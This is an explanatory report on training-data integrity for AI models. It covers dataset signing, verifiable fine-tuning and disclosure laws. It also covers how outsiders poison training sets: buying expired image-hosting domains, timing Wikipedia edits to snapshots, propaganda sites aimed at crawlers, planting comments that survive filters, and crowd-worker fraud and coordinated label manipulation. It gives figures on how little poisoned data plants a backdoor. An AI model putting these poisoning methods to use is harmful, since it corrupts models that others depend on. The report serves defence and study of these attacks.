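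The signature still helps the hospital. When a pharmacist finds the wrong dose, the firm can't plausibly claim it supplied a different file or never promised a review. The hospital can demand its money back and stop using everything else the firm signed. This works best when the buyer knows who the signer is. A signature from an unknown account created last week offers little protection, because the owner can abandon the account and open another. Sherman recommends that organisations "know your supplier" by checking whether the companies in their data supply chain have proper security. A careless supplier may let someone steal its key, and the thief's signatures will look genuine.

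Content credentials, which record a media file's origin and edits, apply the same idea to single files. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and dozens of other companies. If the birdwatcher's camera supported the standard, a developer could check that a picture of a heron came from that camera and see how it was edited afterwards. But the camera would also attach valid credentials to a photograph of a screen showing a fake heron, so the credentials can't prove that the heron was real.

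Longpre and colleagues note that content credentials suit individual files better than compilations. A training set may hold a billion images, and the original signatures no longer match once the developer crops and resizes them. She has to check the credentials first, then keep her own signed record linking each resized image to its original. Credentials also leave out much of what a developer needs to know, such as whether a picture shows a private person or whether its caption is right. Most of the text and images already on the web have no credentials, so a developer who insisted on them would have to discard nearly everything.

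### Proving what a model was trained on

A signed dataset doesn't show that anyone trained on it. A company could publish a clean, licensed dataset and train its model on pirated books. To rule this out, the company would have to prove that it trained the released model only on the published data.

Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, describe a system that does this for fine-tuning. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party convince another that she carried out a computation correctly without revealing her private inputs. A company could therefore prove what it did with confidential data. The process has five steps:

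1. Before training, the company publishes hashes of the starting model, the training settings and the dataset. To get a single hash for the dataset, it hashes each example together with its label and notes on its source and licence. It then hashes these results in pairs, hashes the new results in pairs, and continues until only one is left. Changing any example or note would change this final hash.
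2. For each update, the company draws a batch of examples. It can use a published random seed, so that anyone can work out which examples it drew, or it can keep the choice hidden.
3. It computes the update and a proof that the examples belong to the published dataset and that the calculation followed the published settings.
4. It combines the proofs for all the updates into one.
5. A customer or regulator checks the final proof against the published hashes and the released model.

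In the second step, the company can show that an example belongs to the dataset without revealing the others. It supplies the hashes that were combined, one after another, with that example's hash to produce the final hash. For 200,000 examples, this takes only about 18 hashes.

Proving every calculation in a large model would take far too long, so the system changes only a small part of the model. It uses LoRA, a common method of cheap fine-tuning. A language model consists largely of big tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves a matrix W as it is and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, B and A:

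W + BA

Only B and A change during training. If W has d rows and d columns, it holds d² numbers, while B and A together hold 2dr, where r is a small number called the rank. For d = 4,096 and r = 8, B and A hold about 65,500 numbers, or 0.4% of the 16.8 million in W.

Akgül and colleagues measured how long the proofs took on a server with two to four large graphics processors. Each update took 16.8 seconds to prove at rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16, with examples of up to 2,048 tokens. Doubling the length to 4,096 tokens raised the time at rank 8 to 40 seconds. The final proof was about 4 megabytes and took less than a fifth of a second to check on a laptop. The system has to round numbers and approximate some functions, which made the models slightly worse, raising their perplexity by 2% to 3%.

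The main English dataset had 200,000 examples. With 64 examples per update, one pass takes 3,125 updates, and proving them one after another would take about 15 hours at rank 8 or 27 hours at rank 16. If four processors cost $3 an hour each, the proofs would cost $175 or $325. A bank or hospital that fine-tunes a model once a quarter can afford this.

These results need some caution because Akgül and colleagues don't give the time for an update without a proof, so their figures don't show how many times slower the proofs make training. They also don't name the model they fine-tuned, and the computation needed would depend on its size. The paper's text puts the time saved by a looser approximation at 10.8%, but the times in its table imply about 20%. They say that proving the fine-tuning of a whole model still takes a lot of computation. Pretraining would be much harder to prove because it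 changes every number in the model over trillions of tokens.

A company that can't afford such proofs could train inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that can certify which program is running. In the same experiments, this added 3% to 6% to the running time. The environment confirmed that the program and settings were the published ones, but it didn't prove that the calculations were correct, and the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

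Even a perfect proof has large gaps. It begins with the starting model, so it doesn't show how that model was pretrained or whether it already contained a backdoor. The company writes the notes on source and licence itself, and the proof guarantees only that nobody has changed them. The proof would also be valid if the company's published dataset contained poisoned examples, and around 50 of these were enough to plant a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

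### What the law requires

Few developers would publish this information unprompted, and two laws now require some of it. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that release new general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. Companies with older models have until August 2027. The European Commission's template covers the names of large public datasets, general descriptions of licensed and other private data, and information about synthetic data and the company's web crawlers. For scraped text and images, the company must list the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies may list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is less.

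The summary should let a newspaper find out whether a company scraped its site heavily. It probably won't help the birdwatcher, because her website has a few hundred photographs and would fall well outside the top 10%. The summary also won't show which articles the company took from the newspaper, or whether the company bought, scraped or pirated a particular copy.

California's AB 2013 took effect in January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems released since the start of 2022 and available to Californians. Developers must post a high-level summary of their training data on their websites, including:

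- the sources or owners of the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them
- roughly how many data points they contain, and of what types
- whether they include copyrighted material or personal information
- how the developer cleaned or processed them, and for what purpose
- when the data were collected and first used, and whether the developer used synthetic data

The law lets developers give the number of data points as a general range. A developer could write that it used "billions of publicly available web pages, some of which are under copyright", and it is unclear how much more detail a court would demand.

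Neither law requires the kinds of evidence described above. A company can meet both with an unsigned web page, which outsiders can't check against the data. Voluntary guidance on AI data security, issued in May 2025 by NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and their partners, recommends that organisations track where their data came from, sign each trusted revision, and keep a signed log that people can add to but not delete from. Such a log would protect an honest company against later tampering and, if someone outside holds a copy, make it harder for a dishonest one to rewrite its history.

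### What developers publish, and the case for secrecy

Voluntary disclosure has been poor. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues wrote that the makers of ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2 had not revealed even basic information about their training data. Smaller developers are often no better, as only 7.1% of Hugging Face models have declared datasets. Some disclosures come only after a lawsuit. The music generator Suno told a US court that its training data included "essentially all music files of reasonable quality that are accessible on the open Internet", according to a filing quoted by Stober and Dornis. A singer who reads that statement still can't confirm that Suno used a particular song.

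At the other end, the builders of projects such as the Common Pile released the text itself along with its sources and licences. They could do this because they chose text that anyone may redistribute. A developer who trained on licensed archives or customer emails can't publish that data but could still describe it.

Companies have some good reasons for secrecy. Choosing and mixing data takes a lot of experimentation, and a detailed recipe would let competitors skip the work. Contracts with publishers may forbid disclosure of their terms. A full list of sources can also expose private individuals, or help an attacker poison the next version of a model by showing, for example, which small websites the developer collects from and which forums supply most of its medical text. Heavy paperwork also favours large companies. Longpre's team, which supports disclosure, warns that an overly demanding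 standard could impose excessive costs on developers with few resources.

Fear of lawsuits is a weaker reason for secrecy. If a company hides its sources because it had no right to use them, secrecy protects the company and harms the owners. They generally need to show that the company had access to their work, which they can't easily do when the training set is secret. Secrecy also hurts other developers. Someone who fine-tunes a model can't tell whether its maker trained it on the questions she plans to test it with, or on a dataset that a hub has since withdrawn.

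Some forms of disclosure avoid most of the harm. Longpre's team suggests that a company with strong reasons for confidentiality should at least publish overall statistics, and that regulators could offer legal protection to companies that disclose more. A company could also publish a hash of its dataset before training and keep the contents private. If a publisher later sued, a court-appointed expert could inspect the dataset and use the hash to confirm that the company hadn't removed anything. The expert would still need some evidence that the company had trained on this dataset and no other, and nobody can yet prove that for a large pretrained model at a reasonable cost.

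## How can outsiders alter data gathered from the web?

A hash can show that a file has changed, but only if someone computed it before the change. Most large image datasets came without hashes for their pictures, which sit on websites that the maintainers don't control. Earlier researchers mostly assumed that an attacker could alter training data, and studied the damage she could do. In a study published in 2023 and revised in 2024, Carlini and colleagues examined whether she could alter the data at all. They measured how much of ten image datasets an outsider could have replaced, and estimated how many Wikipedia articles she could have changed in the copies that developers download.

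### Buying an address on the list

Maintainers publish some image datasets as lists of URLs to avoid the storage costs, privacy problems and copyright claims of distributing the pictures themselves. The pictures at those URLs can change after the list is published.

If the birdwatcher with the heron photograph lets her domain lapse, its next owner can put a different picture at the old address, and everyone who downloads the dataset after that gets the new picture with the caption "grey heron, March". The new owner can't edit the caption, because it is stored in the list, but can look for domains whose captions suit their purpose. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer saw one picture and later users see another. Developers who downloaded the dataset earlier are unaffected.

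The team looked up every domain in the datasets in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres, and counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed. They then checked which expired domains a registrar was offering for sale. They left out domains held by speculators, which are often expensive and slow to buy. The table gives the results for six of the datasets.

| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Full downloads per month |
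|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | at least 7 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | at least 5 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | at least 10 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | at least 29 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | at least 0.17% | at least 3 |
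| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | at least 7 |

At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which is about 41,000 images in the first or 75,000 in the second.

Older datasets tend to have a larger share of expired domains, but they are also smaller. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled about 600 pictures in FaceScrub and about 750,000 in COYO-700M. The team found that even on the day COYO-700M was released, $1,000 would buy control of 0.1% of it. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the addresses, and some of the earliest domains had expired by then.

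Replacing pictures only matters if people still download the dataset. To see whether they do, the team bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged requests from August 2022 onwards. They answered every request with an error message, so nobody received a false picture. They counted a full download only if one IP address requested at least 90% of the pictures they controlled in that dataset, and if those pictures made up at least half of that address's requests. By this test, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads. The true number is probably higher, since the test would have missed downloads spread over several machines.

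The team also used a private copy of LAION-400M to test whether replacing pictures would change a model. For each of ten target labels, such as "apple", they replaced 1,000 pictures (0.00025% of the dataset) that had suitable captions and sat on cheap expired domains. An image model trained on the altered copy gave a chosen picture the wrong label the team wanted for 60% of the targets. Similar replacements made a safety filter flag harmless pictures as obscene about 90% of the time.

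Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already carried out such an attack. They considered a domain suspicious if it had a new owner and returned different pictures from those in the original dataset. In Conceptual Captions 3M, they examined every domain with more than ten images and found one such domain, owned by a speculator who showed an advertisement in place of every picture. LAION-400M was harder to search, because by August 2022 about 183 million of its pictures no longer closely matched the originals. The team checked a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the largest number of changed pictures, and found nothing malicious.

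This is fairly good evidence that nobody had carried out a large, crude attack on these two datasets by 2022. It is weaker evidence against small attacks, because the list has 5.6 million domains and the sample could easily have missed someone who replaced a thousand pictures on a few of them.

### Exact fingerprints and what they cost

As a defence, Carlini and colleagues recommend a cryptographic hash for every picture. The maintainer computes the hashes before any attack and publishes them with the list, and the download program discards any picture that doesn't match its hash. Someone who buys the heron's domain can still serve a different picture, but the program will discard it.

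The program will also throw away many harmless pictures. A website may compress its images again, crop them, or replace them with sharper versions, all of which change the hash. The team had the original files of Conceptual Captions 3M from 2018 and compared them with a new download in 2023. Of the 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash and the other 1.8 million had changed. An attacker with $1,000 could have replaced at least 2,600 pictures in this dataset, so a developer who checks hashes loses nearly 700 changed pictures for each one that the attacker could have replaced.

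A perceptual hash is a looser fingerprint that describes roughly what a picture looks like, so a picture of a heron still matches after a harmless change such as resizing. COYO-700M includes perceptual hashes for this reason. However, an attacker can adjust a poisoned picture until its perceptual hash matches the original's. Gradual adjustment doesn't work against a cryptographic hash, because even a tiny change to the file gives a completely different result. Carlini and colleagues conclude that keeping most of the pictures while stopping the attack will require a new kind of defence.

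Reviewers at a security conference objected that the study's attack only works where standard integrity checks are missing. The team replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked these checks, and that three more had appeared without hashes since they first posted their paper. Both sides have a point. The weakness is old and has a known fix, but applying it can mean losing more than half of the pictures still online, which helps explain why so few developers had done so.

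Six datasets now offer hashes of their images: LAION-400M, the three parts of LAION-5B and the two Conceptual Captions datasets. The team also added an option to check hashes to img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the requests to the team's domains. Users have to turn this option on, and LAION-400M's maintainers kept the hashes optional because many people preferred a more accurate model to a more secure one. Two old face datasets, FaceScrub and PubFig, already had hashes, but only one of the six popular download scripts the team examined for each dataset checked them.

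According to LAION (2024), the organisation computed its hashes in March 2023 in response to the study. After researchers found links to child abuse images in LAION-5B, LAION compared its hashes with lists from child-protection organisations and removed 2,236 links without having to open any of the images. It then released the cleaned list as Re-LAION-5B, which has 5.5 billion entries. Each entry contains an address and a hash of the image file, according to heise online's *RE-LAION-5B*.

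LAION computed these hashes after it had published the original list, so they record what each address returned in March 2023. If someone had replaced a picture before then, the hash would match the replacement. LAION also describes its hashes as MD5, an old type for which people can deliberately create two different files with the same hash. This could help someone who supplied the original picture and planned to swap it later, but not someone who buys the heron's domain, because she has to match a file that the birdwatcher made.

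The lists remain in use. Hugging Face has reported 4,269 downloads in one month for one English-language part of Re-LAION. This figure counts downloads of the list, not the pictures, so it isn't comparable with the figures in the table. It also doesn't show how many users checked the hashes.

### Edits that a snapshot keeps

Wikipedia asks people who want its text in bulk to download a snapshot instead of crawling the live site. This protects those people from expired domains, but it gives outsiders another way to alter the data. If the snapshot program copies an article in the few minutes before a moderator removes a vandal's edit, the edit stays in that snapshot and in every dataset built from it.

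A short-lived malicious edit to Wikipedia will rarely enter a snapshot by accident. If Wikipedia copies each article twice a month, an edit that lasts ten minutes at a random time has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being copied. The chance is much higher if the vandal can predict when a particular article will be copied and edit it just before then. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning, and they found that the copying was regular enough to make it possible.

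The researchers estimated that an attacker who made one attempt per article could have got malicious edits into the snapshot for 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. They based this on 18 months of past edits and how long moderators had taken to undo the bad ones, and made no edits themselves.

Some assumptions lower the estimate and others raise it. It assumes the least favourable timing wherever the records were unclear, and allows only one attempt per article. But it also relies on the best timing, chosen with hindsight, and assumes that Wikipedia doesn't block the attacker, when anyone who tried to vandalise millions of articles in a day would soon face editing limits and bans. The figure is therefore more useful as the chance that a single edit succeeds than as the share of the encyclopaedia that an attacker could alter. At 6.5% per attempt, an attacker would need to edit about 3,800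 articles to leave 250 poisoned ones, the number that planted a simple backdoor in the experiments described earlier.

Of 35 non-English editions of Wikipedia, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, and the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. Smaller editions take less time to copy and change less between snapshots, which makes the copying more predictable. Developers also depend on them more. Wikipedia supplied all the text for the multilingual version of BERT, an early language model from Google, but only 1.5% of the Pile. In Dolma 3, a more recent collection of mostly web text, it makes up 0.067% of the documents, according to Graf and colleagues.

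One of the two defences Carlini and colleagues suggest is to copy the articles in random order, so that nobody can predict when a particular article will be copied. Moderators of English Wikipedia took 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism. If the program spread the copying randomly over 24 hours, an edit that lasted 2.5 hours would have about a one in ten chance of being copied. This defence costs very little, but it is less effective against someone who uses several accounts to restore the edit each time a moderator removes it.

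The other defence is to hold the snapshot for a day before release and apply any corrections that moderators make in the meantime. Of the bad edits that moderators eventually undid, they had undone about half within five minutes and 90% within a day, so waiting a day would cut the share of these edits that get through from about 50% to 10%. The text would be a day older, which hardly matters for training. It is harder to decide whose corrections to accept, because an attacker could use the waiting period to delete true sentences. Neither defence works against a false statement that no moderator notices.

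The study reports that researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem before publication. It doesn't report any change to the snapshots, so developers in 2026 shouldn't assume that either defence is in place.

Carlini and colleagues never edited a Wikipedia article or served a false picture, but some later accounts treat their study as a record of real attacks. For example, *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) lists "Wikipedia and LAION Attacks (2023)" among prominent real-world cases.

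### The Pravda network

An outsider can also publish her own pages and wait for crawlers to collect them. In February 2024, the French government agency VIGINUM exposed a network of more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda in many languages. Researchers now call it the Pravda network. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper about a multilingual language model, the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024.

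Several researchers believe these articles are meant for machines. The American Sunlight Project recalls in *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* that it found the websites so unpleasant to use that human readers hardly seemed to be the target. The group coined the term "LLM grooming" for the mass production of false stories to influence language models. A journalist at the German broadcaster NDR reached a similar conclusion about the network's German site. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that the site had published over 800,000 articles in three years, and that 80% of its sources were channels on the messaging app Telegram.

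A separate Russian operation provides more direct evidence of intent. In June 2026, Bloomberg reported on 73 leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian contractor under US, British and EU sanctions. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) summarises the plans, which included sites resembling Wikipedia and about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany, with the stated purpose of influencing search engines and chatbots. At least three of the imitation encyclopaedias went online before their hosting company blocked them. The documents show the contractor's intent, but not that it changed any model.

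### Training data or web search?

A chatbot can repeat a false article because its developer trained the model on it or because the chatbot found it in a web search while answering a question. If the article came only from a search, the problem can end as soon as the search tool stops returning the page. Removing something that a model learned in training is much harder.

Most of the published evidence about the Pravda network concerns chatbots' answers. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten leading chatbots in early 2025. According to PCtipp's *KI fällt auf Moskaus Fake-News-Lawine rein*, the chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of cases, and seven of them cited specific Pravda articles. Those citations suggest that the chatbots found the articles through web search, because models rarely reproduce an article's exact address from memory. The cause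 of the answers without citations is unclear, because much of the network's content comes from elsewhere and a model could have learned the same claim from Russian state media.

Later studies give mixed results. The British think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by another Russian propaganda outlet. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that about one answer in six supported the claims, 31% used them without mentioning where they came from, and 52% refuted them. One answer, from a model by the French company Mistral, named an article by the outlet as its source. In NDR's test, chatbots cited the Pravda network in only two of 30 answers.

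24 Kanal's *Найпопулярніші чат-боти піарять сайти з російською пропагандою* reports that chatbots sent at least 300,000 visits to sanctioned or pro-Kremlin Russian sites in the last quarter of 2025. Claude accounted for almost a tenth of the referrals to News Pravda. People can only follow a link that the chatbot has shown them, so these visits are good evidence that chatbots cite the sites, but almost no evidence about what they were trained on.

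The American Sunlight Project estimates that chatbot users in the EU receive at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine each month. It multiplied several rough estimates to get this number, including survey data on how many people get news from chatbots and search data on interest in Ukraine, so an error in any of them carries through to the result. The estimate also doesn't separate influence through web search from influence through training data.

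It is still quite plausible that some of the articles have reached training data. Common Crawl adds between three and five billion pages a month, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). If it collected all 3.6 million articles from 2024, they would make up between 0.006% and 0.01% of a year's pages. Graf and colleagues found that poisoning 0.001% of the training tokens was enough to shift a model's preferences between companies, although clean fine-tuning then removed much of the effect. The network's output is therefore large enough to matter if crawlers collect a good part of it and filters let it through. Its share could be far higher in a language with little text online.

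Researchers could test this more directly by searching an open training dataset for the network's domains, or by turning off a model's web search and asking it about a false claim that has appeared only on those sites. A model that repeats the claim in detail probably learned it in training.

### Artists and activists

TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who hope to make future models less reliable by spoiling their training data, partly to discourage companies from collecting creative work without permission. Some propose flooding the web with misleading text. Artists use tools such as Nightshade, which changes an image in ways people can barely see but that cause a model trained on it to learn the wrong thing.

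These methods probably have quite different effects. If a thousand activists each invent different nonsense, their errors will largely cancel out, as ordinary mistakes do. Nightshade is more like clean-label poisoning, because its changes are deliberate and hard for a human inspector to see. TechRadar doesn't identify a commercial model that either method has damaged. It suggests that specialised systems in hospitals or banks may be more vulnerable than the big chatbots, since they often rely on narrower datasets and fewer security checks.

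If an artist's original drawing is already in a URL-list dataset and she replaces it with an altered version in protest, a developer who checks hashes will discard the new file. Her drawing then drops out of that developer's training set, which may be what she wanted. But if she posts only the altered version from the start, the maintainer will compute the hash from that version and the check will pass.

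### What do developers filter out?

TechRadar notes that companies filter, clean and review their data, which makes a commercial model much harder to poison than a Wikipedia paragraph. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* says that developers generally use filtered versions of Common Crawl, because the full crawl contains many duplicates, leftover page code, hate speech and adult content. But none of these filters checks whether a page is true or who wrote it.

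Graf and colleagues measured how well ordinary filters stop planted text. They considered an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites, and replaced real comments with poisoned ones in copies of crawled pages, so that no live site was affected. They then ran the pages through the filters used for Dolma 3. For 100,000 web pages chosen at random, the results work out as follows:

| Stage | Pages still carrying the poison |
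|---|---|
| Page has a comment section (3.4%) | 3,400 |
| Comment survives when software extracts the text (71.9%) | 2,445 |
| Page passes rules on length, repetition and blocked sites (28.8%) | 704 |
| Page passes the English-language filter (40.4%) | 284 |
| Page passes the quality filter (47.1%) | 134 |

About 0.13% of the pages would therefore end up poisoned in the final dataset. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents would have to try to poison nearly 190,000 pages chosen at random, or about 6,300 if she chose only pages with comment sections.

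The filters remove most pages, whether poisoned or not, so they don't make the poison much rarer in the dataset. After extraction, 5.5% of pages with poisoned comments passed all the filters, compared with 7.2% of the same kind of pages with their natural comments. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. In the team's tests, this removed gibberish and other unnatural strings but left about two thirds of the false claims.

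These figures come from a simulation of one open set of filters. Many websites block automated comments or require a login, so the real number of usable pages is probably lower. The same team also found that poisoned advertisements don't reach the text of a crawl like Common Crawl, because a browser loads them separately after it opens the page.

Graf and colleagues suggest that developers do more by removing comments before training, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post anonymously, and comparing successive crawls to find newly added text. Removing all comments would be simple, but would also delete useful ones, such as corrections to a recipe or a bug fix.

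A developer can also block known propaganda sites. *TildeOpen LLM* excluded domains sanctioned under EU law, including the Pravda network, and filtered its Russian-language data by topic. Its developers believe they were the first to filter out state propaganda this way. Blocking a domain is easy and works well for pages on that domain, but it doesn't remove the same claims from other sites. NDR's journalists warn that the Pravda network also spreads its material through Wikipedia.

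Much less is known about the largest commercial models. OpenAI told reporters that it filters harmful content and works to detect covert influence campaigns, but that statement concerned ChatGPT in general and gave no figures. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google decide for themselves what to reveal about their training data (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026). Their filters may be much better than those of the open projects, but outsiders can't measure how much planted text gets through them, as Graf and colleagues did with Dolma 3's filters.

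## How do crowd workers, labelling firms and dataset hubs expose a training set?

A developer who buys labels and written answers depends on people she never meets, rather than on what crawlers happen to find. She knows which firm she paid, but rarely knows who did the work, whether that person had the promised qualifications, or whether a chatbot did it instead. If she downloads a dataset from a hub, she may know only the name of the account that uploaded it.

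### How companies buy labelling

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 outside companies for labelling and similar work, according to Silva's report for the Dutch research organisation SOMO, *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*. Amazon alone appears to use 18. Some are outsourcing firms, such as TELUS Digital, which employ or contract workers to serve a client. Others are crowd platforms, such as Mercor and Scale AI, which offer tasks to large pools of remote contractors. Crowd workers generally earn a fixed amount per task, and only if the client approves the result.

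Suppose a company wants 10,000 answers to medical questions, written by nurses. It finds a vendor in its cloud provider's marketplace, and the vendor passes the job to a crowd platform. The platform gives some questions to an account registered to a nurse in Madrid. She has rented the account to a man in Nairobi who has never worked in a hospital, and he pastes the questions into a chatbot.

Only the nurse and the man in Nairobi know who did the work. The company sees the marketplace listing, the contract and the finished answers. The vendor may also see an account number, the time spent on each answer and the account's approval rate. The platform has the nurse's identity document, her payment details and an IP address that appears to be in Spain.

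Silva found that Amazon checks the labelling vendors it recommends for cybersecurity, technology controls and whether employees sign non-disclosure agreements. A vendor could pass all these checks without knowing who uses its accounts.

In 2025 Amazon, Google and Meta refused to disclose which labelling services they had used for their AI models. Companies also change suppliers quickly. Google dropped Appen in 2024 and Scale AI in 2025, after Meta agreed to buy 49% of Scale AI. In November 2026, Perrigo reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that the labelling firm Sama was winding down and selling its assets. Its former customers may soon have nobody to ask about strange labels in an old dataset, and would have to rely on any records of each worker's labels they obtained at the time.

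### Piece pay and rented accounts

Workers who are paid per task earn more by working faster. Suppose a task pays 50 cents and takes three minutes to do properly, or $10 an hour. A worker who has a chatbot do it in 30 seconds can earn $60 an hour. Even if the client rejects half of this work, the worker makes three times as much as an honest one. Cheating earns less than honest work only when the client rejects more than five tasks in six.

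A ban is a much more serious threat to a worker with one account and a good record than to someone who can easily get another account. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in accounts on Outlier, a crowd platform owned by Scale AI. Outlier pays workers according to local wages, so people in low-wage countries want accounts from rich ones. Sellers advertise verified accounts on Facebook and WhatsApp, and account owners hire others to do the work for a share of the pay. Workers hide their location with residential proxies, which route their traffic through an ordinary home connection. Platforms find these harder to detect than commercial VPNs, whose addresses are well known.

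The reporters advertised an account under a false name, offering the worker 40% of the earnings. Six people from Kenya expressed interest. One showed them a Canadian account he had used the previous week and said its owner paid him 50%. Another said Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

Some of these claims may be sales talk. When the reporters tried to buy an account for $70, the seller demanded more money and never delivered. If the 40 blocked accounts existed, the platform does catch some people. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it monitors behaviour for signs of fraud. It didn't directly answer whether it can be sure that the registered person does the work.

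Someone who rents an account may still do good work. A chemist in Nairobi could write excellent chemistry answers on a Canadian's account, and one of the Kenyan workers said that poor work was what got accounts suspended. But the buyer's record of who wrote the answers is still false, and people with worse motives can rent accounts in the same market.

### Work that buyers did not pay for

In 2025 the magazine *Inc.* reported on internal documents from a Scale AI project that was supposed to use experts to train Google's models. Landymore summarises the report in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded the project with spam, including gibberish, false information and reasoning copied from ChatGPT. A former manager said that nobody checked whether workers had the required degrees, and that another team once sent his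 group 800 spammers. Some workers whom Scale had removed used a VPN to return.

Scale disputed the report, saying it had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before anything reached customers. Both accounts could be partly true, because the documents cover what workers submitted, not what Google received. *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, on casilli.fr, cites a later investigation by the news organisation Africa Uncensored, which found that thousands of highly qualified recruits sat idle for months while others did the work for minimal pay. That finding is consistent with the complaint about missing experts, but it doesn't show how much spam reached customers.

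Chatbots have made it easy to submit bad work that reads well. A 2023 study of a text-summarising task estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, one of the oldest crowd platforms, used language models. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran surveys two years later on Mechanical Turk and on Prolific, a platform popular with academics. They recorded keystrokes and pasting, and flagged people who either copied the questions and pasted text from elsewhere, pasted at least as many times as there were open questions, or admitted using a language model.

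Researchers flagged 83.7% of 49 people on Mechanical Turk and 8% of 50 on Prolific as likely to have used a model, but had no way to confirm who had. Because the samples are small, the true shares could be anywhere from about 71% to 91% on Mechanical Turk and from 3% to 19% on Prolific. The gap between the platforms is still far too large to be due to chance, so a single figure for "crowd workers" would be misleading.

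Common defences against AI use worked unevenly. Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific to avoid AI, and none appeared to use it, though the rate without this request was already low enough that the result could be partly luck. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled copying and pasting, but at least 27.5% of participants may still have used a model, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. In 13.7% of cases the keystroke record was missing, which suggests that the participants had tampered with the page.

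Researchers often miss answers that crowd workers wrote with language models, or don't know how to respond to them. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers. Forty-four of the researchers had noticed answers written by language models. Of those 44, 57% removed such answers, but 14% kept at least some without marking them. Some of the other 56 researchers may not have looked.

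Unusually fast work is a poor sign of AI-written answers, although 64% of the researchers who had noticed such answers used it as one. In the survey by Xu and Malkin, people flagged for using a model took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but it doesn't support the idea that people who use a model finish faster.

Contractors on better-paid projects use chatbots too. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that OpenAI's contractors had lost work for using them. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, some of these projects involve more than 10,000 contractors, and one worker said that "tons" had been caught. Mercor, which employed two of the sources, replied that its contracts prohibit language models and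 that it removes anyone it confirms has used one. The reports give no rate, so it is unclear whether it is closer to the 8% on Prolific or the 84% on Mechanical Turk.

The workers who get caught may be the least careful ones. One AI trainer told *New Scientist* that she asks a chatbot to avoid the usual signs of machine writing, according to HuffPost Greece. Internal rules for OpenAI's projects bar reviewers from using AI detection tools because the tools are unreliable. Reviewers must instead judge the overall pattern, and they must not tell workers what raised suspicion.

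### Fraud for pay and sabotage

Nearly all these people wanted to be paid for less work. They didn't care how the finished model behaved, so they chose whatever answer was quickest. A saboteur wants a particular answer in the dataset and may work slowly and carefully to get it there.

One contractor told Cox's publication, 404 Media, that they either chose answers at random or "purposely" picked the worst one. A random choice between two answers is right half the time, so if 5% of the labels are random, about 2.5% of all the labels will be wrong. If the same workers always pick the worse answer, 5% will be wrong, and all the errors will push the model in the same direction. This contractor worked alone and seems to have acted out of resentment rather than to plant a particular behaviour. A buyer who re-labels a sample will probably notice such a worker, because so many of their answers are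 bad.

### When workers coordinate

Majority voting protects a dataset against people who make different mistakes. It is weaker against one person with many accounts, who can make all of them give the same wrong answer. If the attacker holds a share p of the accounts and the platform randomly assigns three accounts to each item, she controls the majority with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³

For p = 5%, this is 0.725%, or 725 items in 100,000. The table gives the number of items she controls for other shares.

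| Attacker's share of accounts | One label per item | Three labels | Five labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 30 | 1 |
| 5% | 5,000 | 725 | 116 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 2,800 | 856 |
| 20% | 20,000 | 10,400 | 5,792 |

Honest workers' mistakes also help the attacker. On another 13.5% of items, she controls one of the three accounts, and her label wins if either honest worker makes a mistake. If honest workers err on 10% of items and she always votes for the wrong label, the final error rate rises from 2.8% to 5.7%.

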